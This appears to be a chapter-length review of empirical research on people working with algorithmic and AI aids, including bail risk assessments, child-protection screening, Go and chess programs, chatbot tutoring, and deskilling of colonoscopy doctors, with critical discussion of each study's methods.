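Unlike Kentucky, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized experiment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a random half of first hearings included the Public Safety Assessment, and in the other half the court officials and lawyers did not see it. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return, with no money required.

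Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They could calculate the recommendation even when the judge had not seen it. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge set cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
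| Judge set cash bail when the recommendation was release | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The recommendation slightly changed who got cash bail but had almost no effect on how many people did. Judges who saw a recommendation for cash bail rejected it nearly half the time. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found suggestive evidence that the assessment made judges more lenient toward women at every risk level and stricter toward high-risk men.

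To test whether decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as right for anyone who would miss court or commit a crime if released on a signature, and release as right for everyone else. Nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done if released, but randomisation still makes it possible to compare the two groups' errors.

Suppose that judges without the assessment release 700 of 1,000 defendants on a signature, of whom 560 behave and 140 do not. With the assessment, they release 690 of another 1,000, of whom 555 behave and 135 do not. That is 5 fewer mistaken releases. Because assignment was random, both groups should include about the same number of people who would behave if released. If 5 fewer of them were released, 5 more must have got cash bail they did not need:

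rise in needless bail = correct releases without the assessment − correct releases with it

The total number of mistakes is therefore the same in both groups, even though the researchers never learn how many people in either group got needless bail.

With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judges' error rate, though they describe the analysis as an illustration of the method on interim data. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion by comparing the two groups' outcomes. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released on a signature when officials saw the assessment and 58% when they did not. Yet among all defendants, 28% of those whose assessment was shown and 27% of those whose assessment was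 withheld had a new alleged crime before their case ended. Missed court dates, violent crimes, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The assessment may not have predicted risk well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail may also have made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if given low cash bail.

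The second explanation raises a problem for Ben-Michael and colleagues' definition of a right decision. If someone would miss court with or without cash bail, the method counts imposing it as right, even though it makes no difference. They acknowledge that a fuller definition would consider what each person would do under both decisions, but that requires stronger assumptions, because only one of the two outcomes can be observed for each person.

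The trial may also have understated the assessment's influence because the same officials decided cases with and without it. They could have learned which kinds of defendant it rated as risky and used that knowledge when they could not see the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues included only first arrests, partly to limit such spillover.

According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county planned to print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

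### When judges overrule the program

No one in Dane County tested the program deciding alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still set limits on how well it would have done, using cases where it recommended bail but the judge released the person. They concluded that it would have imposed much more needless bail than the judges did. A large language model they tested in 2024 as a replacement for the judge also did worse, though newer models may perform differently.

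The comparison depends on counting needless bail and a violent crime after release as equally bad mistakes. The program recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while only 5% of defendants had a new violent crime on record. If about 5% would have committed one after release, the program recommended bail needlessly in at least 31% of cases. Releasing everyone would be a mistake in only about 5%. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless bail would judge both policies differently.

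In another court system, by contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Researchers can study overrides without a randomised trial if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The strict one releases 700, of whom 105 offend again, and the lenient one releases 900, of whom 180 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, then 75 of the 200 extra people offend again, or 37.5%. That is an estimate of how often some of the strict judge's detainees would have offended if released. The estimate fails if the two judges worry about different defendants.

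The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies cover different courts and programs and use different measures. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe Angelova and colleagues' measure as misconduct among released defendants, which does not directly count needless bail. A program that recommends bail more often than judges do, as Dane County's did, can score well on that measure and still recommend bail for many people unnecessarily.

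Judges may also override a program because they want something it does not measure. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia judges who received risk assessments when sentencing people for felonies. The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges had other goals. For example, a judge might give a young offender with a high risk score a shorter sentence because he seems less to blame.

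The Virginia study examined the state's adoption of the assessments, which was not a randomised trial, and judged the results by later crime and imprisonment. Sentences became longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower scores, but the study detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. According to the abstract of Stevenson's 2021 Harvard Data Science Initiative keynote, the state had explicitly told judges that the assessments were meant to reduce the prison population. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 version of the paper reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

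### Wrong scores in child protection

Court records show how often officials follow a program's recommendations, but seldom whether they follow wrong ones. Calculation errors provide a rare test because researchers can work out what the recommendation should have been. Albright cites a 2012 study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl used errors in calculating sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave. This is overreliance as laboratory studies use the term, and it occurred in real cases with an aid much simpler than AI.

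De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a similar accident in child protection in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, a call worker decides whether to investigate. For each child linked to the call, a program estimates the risk of another report and the risk of later removal from home. The worker sees the highest score, along with what the caller said and the family's records. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the program labels the call "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

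For some calls, the program miscalculated information about the family's history with child services. The workers could look up the correct information in the county's systems. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, reports that this allowed them to make better-informed decisions. They also chose to investigate some families with low scores because of their own experience or because they had information the program did not.

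Nobody randomised the errors, but they help researchers get around part of the unseen-outcome problem. Researchers can compare the displayed score with the one the correct history would have produced, and check whether workers' decisions followed the incorrect score, without knowing what would have happened to the child.

Such a test covers only one kind of mistake, though. A worker who can open the family's file may notice that the program has missed an earlier report, but the file helps less when the program has the right facts and still makes a bad prediction. Even an accurate removal score is a flawed guide to danger, because it predicts whether officials will remove the child, not whether the child will be harmed. If officials have been too quick to remove children from some families in the past, the program will predict more removals from similar families.

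Unlike participants in most laboratory tasks, the call workers had a separate source to check the score against, and checking was part of their job. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, people overrelied on the aid less when they could easily verify its answer. The child protection study is consistent with that finding, although it did not compare workers with and without the records.

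### A banker between the AI and the customer

In finance, the person who receives an AI's recommendation may pass it on to someone else. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment to measure how closely customers of a large European savings bank followed investment advice. Some of the advice came from an AI alone, and the rest came from a human banker who saw the AI's advice and had the final say.

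Giving the banker the final say did not make the advice worse, whereas in many laboratory experiments people with an AI did worse than the AI alone. The result does not show that the bankers added anything, though. A press release from HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, is more cautious, saying that bankers as gatekeepers "do not necessarily compromise" the quality of the advice.

Customers followed the advice more when a banker had been involved. Evidence from the field experiment and a further online experiment suggested that a person's involvement made the advice more emotionally appealing, which the press release describes as greater comfort with the decision. The researchers ruled out the explanation that customers thought the banker and the AI together gave better advice.

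This complicates the usual case for keeping a person in charge. If a banker's approval makes customers comfortable following good advice they would otherwise ignore, it helps them. But it could also make them more likely to follow bad advice that the banker failed to catch. The banker, who is supposed to guard against overreliance, would then increase it among customers. The finding about appeal makes this plausible, but testing it would require advice known to be bad.

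Unseen outcomes are less of a problem in investing than in bail or lending. Market prices are public, and one customer's purchase hardly affects them, so anyone can work out what a rejected portfolio would have earned. But Fok and Weld's objection to grading by outcomes still applies. A retired customer who puts all her savings into one company's shares may earn more than a neighbour with a balanced fund, but the advice to buy them was still bad because she could not afford to lose the money.

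## Go and chess after superhuman programs

Chess and Go players can learn more than an investor who looks up what a rejected portfolio would have earned, because a program can estimate the value of every move they passed up. The best programs now play far better than any person. Riedl and Bogert (2024) calculate in *Who Benefits from AI?* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the strongest chess player in history, would win only about 12 games in 1,000 against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

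Tournaments forbid players to consult programs during a game, but players study with them before and afterwards. Players therefore see the program's evaluation of every move, but only after they have made their decisions. Since complete records of tournament games go back decades, researchers can check whether people play better unaided after studying with a system much stronger than they are.

The best evidence comes from Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid and compete for territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Players could not use AlphaGo themselves, but in 2017 other developers released strong programs that anyone could run.

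### Grading seventy years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player actually made:

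decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance after the player's move)

If the program's move would give a player a 52% chance of winning and her own move gives 49%, her decision scores 97. The analysis covers the first 60 moves of each game.

Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose by about 0.6 points per move after 2016 and 2017. Such a sudden rise is hard to attribute to gradual improvements in training.

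Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. For each game, they found the first move that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 therefore scores 50. This index tends to fall over time, since each new game adds sequences to the database, but it jumped after 2016 and 2017 because players were leaving familiar openings sooner.

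In the paper's data, novelty directly accounts for only a small part of the improvement that the title credits to it. Before the programs arrived, the move that departed from known sequences of play was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, because these moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60. But each game has only one such move, so its extra improvement accounts for about 1% of the average gain. New openings may also have led to positions that players handled better, but the analysis does not test this, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

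### Copying moves or learning from them

Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' openings. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, report some results that fit this explanation. They graded moves from 24,973 professional games played between 2015 and 2019. Leela, the first strong program that players could use, came out in February 2017. Before then, a player's average move over the first 30 moves of a game was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best move. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 30.5%, and players chose the program's best move more often.

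The gains were also concentrated in the opening. Younger players improved by an average of about 0.20 points more than older ones over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.05 points more over the first 180. If they had gained nothing extra after move 30, the average difference over 180 moves would still be about 0.03 points.

Shin and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation in several ways. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, yet quality also rose in moves 21 to 50. It rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves that players made just after an opponent had departed from it. They also added 600,000 moves from the program's own games to the database, as if those games had been played before 2016. Novelty still jumped, so players were not just repeating sequences from those games.

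These tests are good evidence that players were not memorising whole games, but weaker evidence that they were not memorising fragments. A memorised corner pattern can recur on an otherwise new board. Programs also usually show several good moves, so a player who memorised the second-best would be counted as disagreeing with the program.

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), tested whether seeing more than a program's moves made a difference. It relied on the moves becoming available before the evaluations. After AlphaGo's victory, professionals could see its moves, including 50 games it had played against itself, but not how it evaluated them. In October 2017 a free program called Leela Zero appeared, and study tools built on it showed the chance of winning after each promising move and the likely continuation. Players could also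 try their own moves and see how the program would respond.

Across 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, move quality barely improved in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and October 2017, but clearly improved afterwards. The improvement came in the first 50 moves of a game, and moves 51 to 140 hardly changed. The comparison group was players doing military service, who had little access to the programs. Relative to them, players with access closed the gap to the program by 0.28 percentage points per move after October 2017, and by a statistically insignificant 0.08 in the earlier period. Players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, did not get significantly worse, so military service alone probably does not explain the difference.

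The 2020 paper concludes that players learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. But Leela Zero evaluated any move in any position, including positions from the player's own lost games, and showed the likely continuation, without giving reasons in words. AlphaGo's published games offered far fewer examples, none from the player's own play. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of seeing reasons from the benefit of unlimited evaluations. Players may also have needed more time. Choi and colleagues date the change to the release of Leela, eight months before Leela Zero, but they estimate a gain of only about 0.22 points in the first full quarter, which then grew by about 0.12 points each quarter. Such a gradual rise makes it hard to tell which release started it.

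The number of serious errors, meaning moves that cut the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, fell by about a third after Leela's release. The program's strength seemed to matter. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the best professionals, so playing more games against a machine probably doesn't explain the improvement.

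Every group of professionals had some access to the programs, so Choi and colleagues compared players under 27 with older ones, assuming that the younger players used the programs more. They also found larger gains in China and South Korea than in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. Weaker professionals gained slightly more than the strongest, up to 49% compared with 45%.

All these measures treat a program's judgment as the standard, so players who adopt its style will score better. Game results are a more independent check. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5% in the next three years. Age may explain some of that rise, since the same young players were maturing while their opponents grew older.

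Cheating in online games is another possible confounder. In 2020 a 13-year-old professional admitted using a program in an online match, and the average gap between her moves and the program's in that match was less than half its usual size. But Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019 and the Korean data in March 2020, so the shift to online tournaments during the pandemic can't explain the earlier gains.

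### Better openings, but fewer of them

Players who learn from the same program may also start to play alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the standard corner patterns that Go players have refined over centuries, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. In games from 2003 to 2021, the dominant patterns quickly fell out of use after the programs arrived. A pattern that had almost never been played before became the most popular and soon made up 18.7% of those played. The new patterns also gave the two players more equal chances.

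The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played in the years before the programs, and up to 37% afterwards. The chance that two randomly chosen patterns were the same, which the researchers used as an index of concentration, rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. The strongest players converged most. By 2021, ten patterns accounted for 66.8% of the choices of players in the top tenth and 52.6% of those in the bottom tenth.

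This is compatible with the rise in novelty because the two studies measure different things. Shin and colleagues compared the whole sequence of moves with all earlier games, while Choi and colleagues counted how many players used the same corner patterns. Players can combine a few popular patterns into a game nobody has played before.

Players also spent less time on standard patterns and more on later stages, where they could not prepare with a program. Even if they had partly memorised their new openings, this left them more time to think about the rest of the game.

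Whether the loss of variety matters depends on how good the program is. In Go, the patterns that players abandoned were mostly worse ones. But doctors who all learned from one flawed program could share its errors, and so might doctors who consult the same chatbot.

### Practice and feedback in chess

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied the first chess computers, which were weaker than the best players, as replacements for scarce human training partners. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, the machines became popular in Western countries from the late 1970s, but microchip shortages kept them out of the Soviet Union. The researchers could therefore compare players with and without access, in a sample of over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

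Access to the computers improved players' results, though Choi and colleagues report that only players weaker than the machines benefited. Gaessler and Piezunka also found that people who practised against computers did not meet typically human mistakes and so did not learn to exploit them. Their design assumes that players in both regions would otherwise have followed similar paths. This is doubtful because much else was changing in the Soviet Union around 1989, when the machines reached players there.

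Riedl and Bogert studied what happens when people can choose whether to get feedback from a superhuman program. On Lichess, a free chess site, anyone can ask Stockfish to grade a finished game move by move. The site does not show who made the request, so the researchers used 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against bots, where the human player almost certainly made the request.

Most of these players rarely used the feature. They requested feedback on about 21% of the games they won and 11% of those they lost, although players can probably learn more from a loss. Stronger players were more willing to analyse their losses. Each analysed loss was associated with later moves that were 0.05 points more accurate, and each analysed win with moves that were 0.05 points less accurate, on a scale where the average was 88 out of 100.

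Keen players may improve with or without feedback, and when Riedl and Bogert adjusted for this, the benefit of feedback disappeared. The adjustment requires a variable that changes how much feedback people get without affecting their play in any other way. One variable they used was whether the player had used the feature before. But someone who tries it for the first time may have just decided to take chess more seriously, which would affect their play directly. The table of adjusted results also marks effects of almost zero as highly significant, even where the standard error is larger than the effect, so the calculation needs checking. The study gives good evidence that keen players seek more feedback, but much weaker evidence that feedback has no effect.

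Without that adjustment, each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half. Riedl and Bogert conclude that the feature widens the skill gap. Among Go professionals, by contrast, the weaker players gained slightly more, possibly because professionals' income depends on their results, so even the weaker ones have reason to study hard.

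Chess openings also became less varied. Lichess made 42 major updates between late 2020 and mid-2023, and the release notes for 24 of them contained the word "analysis". The variety of openings on the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations in the 15 days after those updates and rose by 0.19 after the other 18. The fall was barely significant (p = 0.043), though it was larger over 30 days. Attributing it to feedback requires assuming that the 24 updates led more people to use the analysis feature.

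### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Most players must work out for themselves why a program prefers a move. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract the ideas behind the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned chess by playing against itself.

Researchers searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that matched its plans over several moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI program could learn to use it from examples. Then they collected chess positions that illustrated each idea. In one, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fight was. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side.

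Schut and colleagues asked four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, to solve chess positions, study AlphaZero's solutions and try again. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the solutions. They received no explanation in words and had to infer the ideas from examples. To make this possible, the researchers chose the solutions so that each group illustrated a single idea.

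The result shows that the best human players can learn some of the knowledge in a superhuman program. The study compared its four participants only with their own earlier scores, so practice on this type of puzzle could explain part of the gain. The test also measured the grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero, not whether they later won more games.

### What doctors and officials lack

Go players could trust the verdicts they studied because the programs were much stronger than any human, which was not true of most aids in the experiments described earlier. In Buçinca and colleagues' nutrition experiment, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so someone who studied its answers afterwards would have learned the wrong ones along with the right ones. Stronger models reduce this problem, but people still need to be able to check that a model is right often enough in their own field.

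Games also have one goal and a clear result, so a program can score a move by its chance of winning. Bail decisions have no such score, because judges weigh the two kinds of mistake differently and courts never see how a detained defendant would have behaved. *The dual edges of AI* makes a related point about health care and finance, which require less structured skills, such as dealing with customers and regulators.

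Go players also get feedback sooner than radiologists. A player can review a game the same evening, while a radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may learn of it years later or not at all. Hospitals could still imitate some of the players' routine by having radiologists first read old images with known outcomes without the program's help, then compare their answers with the program's and with the biopsy results. Choi and colleagues also see radiology as a field where people could learn from AI in this way. Governments have fewer opportunities to do so, because each crisis differs from the last and nobody can replay it with another policy.

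Go players also have a stronger reason to learn than most workers, because they must eventually play without the program. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same chess players in ordinary tournaments and in tournaments that allowed programs. They concluded that using AI made the players' traditional competitive abilities obsolete. A doctor or programmer whose aid is always on is more like a player in the second kind of tournament, and may lose skills that Go professionals have to keep.

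## Tests of people after the AI is taken away

Tournament games show what Go professionals have learned from a program, but most people who use an aid at work never do the task without it. To find out what they can still do alone, researchers have to test them with the aid switched off.

A low score on such a test can have two causes. The person may never have learned the skill, because the aid did the work that would have taught it, or they may have had the skill and lost it through lack of practice, which is deskilling. Researchers can show that an aid stops people learning in about an hour, using beginners and a comparison group that practises without the aid. To show deskilling, they need people who already have the skill and enough time for it to fade. Most experiments have been short, so researchers know much more about failures to learn than about deskilling.

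### Explanations with and without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from an aid while using it. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions with different meals. Participants answered the first question on each fact alone, got help or feedback on the second, and answered the third alone. For some facts, a simulated AI helped them before they gave their final answer. For others, they answered without AI and then learned either only whether they were right or also why.

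The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

learning = (last score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. If the score falls, the formula divides the fall by the first score instead.

| What the AI showed | Learning with the AI | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning when told right or wrong, and why |
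|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation after a first answer | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Each row is a separate experiment with between 221 and 268 people. In all three, the AI improved answers to the question it helped with. But only people who got an explanation without a recommendation learned more than those who got right-or-wrong feedback alone, and a replication with new participants confirmed this. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion, but they can skip that step if the screen also names the right meal.

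The human-first order did not help people learn, even though they had to think before they saw the AI's answer. The explanation they then saw taught other people a good deal when it came as feedback. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their answer more carefully than optional advice, or may pay less attention to an AI. Participants also read in the instructions that the AI was sometimes wrong, although it never was, so they had less reason to remember the information it gave.

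No experiment directly compared the explanation-only design with either of the others, but the results without AI were similar enough across experiments to make the comparison reasonable. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design and to the recommended meal in the others, which may have drawn attention to the explanation when it appeared alone. People who enjoy demanding mental work learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than other people did (0.26).

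The last question came only minutes after the help, so the experiments cannot show how long the learning lasted. The AI was also never wrong, so they cannot show what people learn when an explanation misleads them, as happened in Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment.

### Students and adults with a chatbot

Bastani and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) compared a chatbot that gave answers with an AI tutor that gave hints. According to the summary in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse on later work without it than students who had practised alone, and the tutor only partly reduced this harm. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse afterwards.

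Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in total. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and participants did three more problems alone. They solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

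Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers selected participants. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because people who could not do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead used a short test before the AI appeared, and they dropped about 12% of each group. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%) but remained significant. The gap in problems skipped (10% against 7%) was no longer significant. The evidence that AI reduced persistence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, although they report both effects again in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

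Most people in the second experiment's AI group used the chatbot to get answers.

| How participants used the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved without AI afterwards | Skipped without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group without AI | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it (third row) solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems than the comparison group, despite having roughly the same practice. They must therefore have differed from the average participant in some way that the first test did not detect. A similar difference may explain some of the gap between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers.

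The participants had presumably learned fractions at school, so the lower scores could reflect less practice that day or irritation at losing the AI, as well as any loss of skill. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and a test the next day might have shown no difference. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants could skip problems without losing money.

### Programmers learning a new library

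In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 experienced programmers learning Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use a GPT-4o chatbot that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin report 17%. They did not finish the task significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the task and fixed them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing this. They point out that people need to be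 able to find errors to check code that an AI has written.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they asked for.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
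| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The last row suggests that people can still learn after taking a complete answer from the AI, if they then try to understand it. But two people are far too few to establish this. Shen and Tamkin also did not randomly assign anyone to a way of using the AI, so programmers who ask follow-up questions may be better learners anyway. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people learned little from explanations shown beside recommendations, but they had not asked for those explanations.

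They expect coding agents, which require fewer questions from the user, to harm learning more than a chatbot does, but they did not test any agents.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot tests on their first platform, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked their participants not to use AI, so some of their unaided scores may include help from AI.

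Some studies found that using AI neither improved nor harmed people's later work without it. Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, such as a performance review, but the improvement disappeared when they did the next task alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same with consultants who used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

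*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site that cannot enforce a ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025. It linked them to two international contests that supervise entrants in person and forbid AI. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding people who use it instead of practicing. The programmers chose how to use AI, so the data cannot show how it affected any one of them.

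### Experienced doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence of loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems now mark suspicious growths on the screen, and in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised this rate by about 8 percentage points.

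Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors who had become used to it still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

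| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined later without AI, compared with about 184 expected at the earlier rate. This was a fall of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the fall was mainly in less dangerous growths.

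But the patients changed as well. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients without AI included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. They may also have differed in ways nobody recorded, since the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

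The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant. If they had become dependent on the AI, it should have made up for some or all of the loss on the days it was on. One would also expect a lower rate if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that doctors in trials of this kind get worse on the days without AI, which makes the AI look more useful than it is.

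The fall was also largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, with or without AI.

In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to the word "deskilling". They argued that if an AI reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and attend more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if a hospital does not preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI fails. Testing this idea would require evidence that doctors improved at something else, but the Polish records did not even include how long doctors spent on inspection. In their response to critics,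 Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Follow-ups in Norway, Japan and Poland

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to look for such an effect. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than counting adenomas.

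| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was taken away, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly differently from before. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with an uncertainty range from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the 31% estimated in Poland is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller loss is possible.

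Pedersen and colleagues think the difference may be due to timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary loss of skill could have worn off. The Norwegian doctors with long experience also gained nothing from the AI, and may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The two studies may also have measured different growths. If the Polish doctors mostly missed very small adenomas, a count of polyps of 5 millimetres or more would not include them.

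The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. On average, they were almost two years into the study by the time they worked without AI again. If they would have reached 40% by then through ordinary practice, a rate of 36% would mean that using AI left them worse off, even though it is higher than their starting rate. We can't tell whether this happened without a comparison group of trainees who never used AI. The result is also hard to interpret because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

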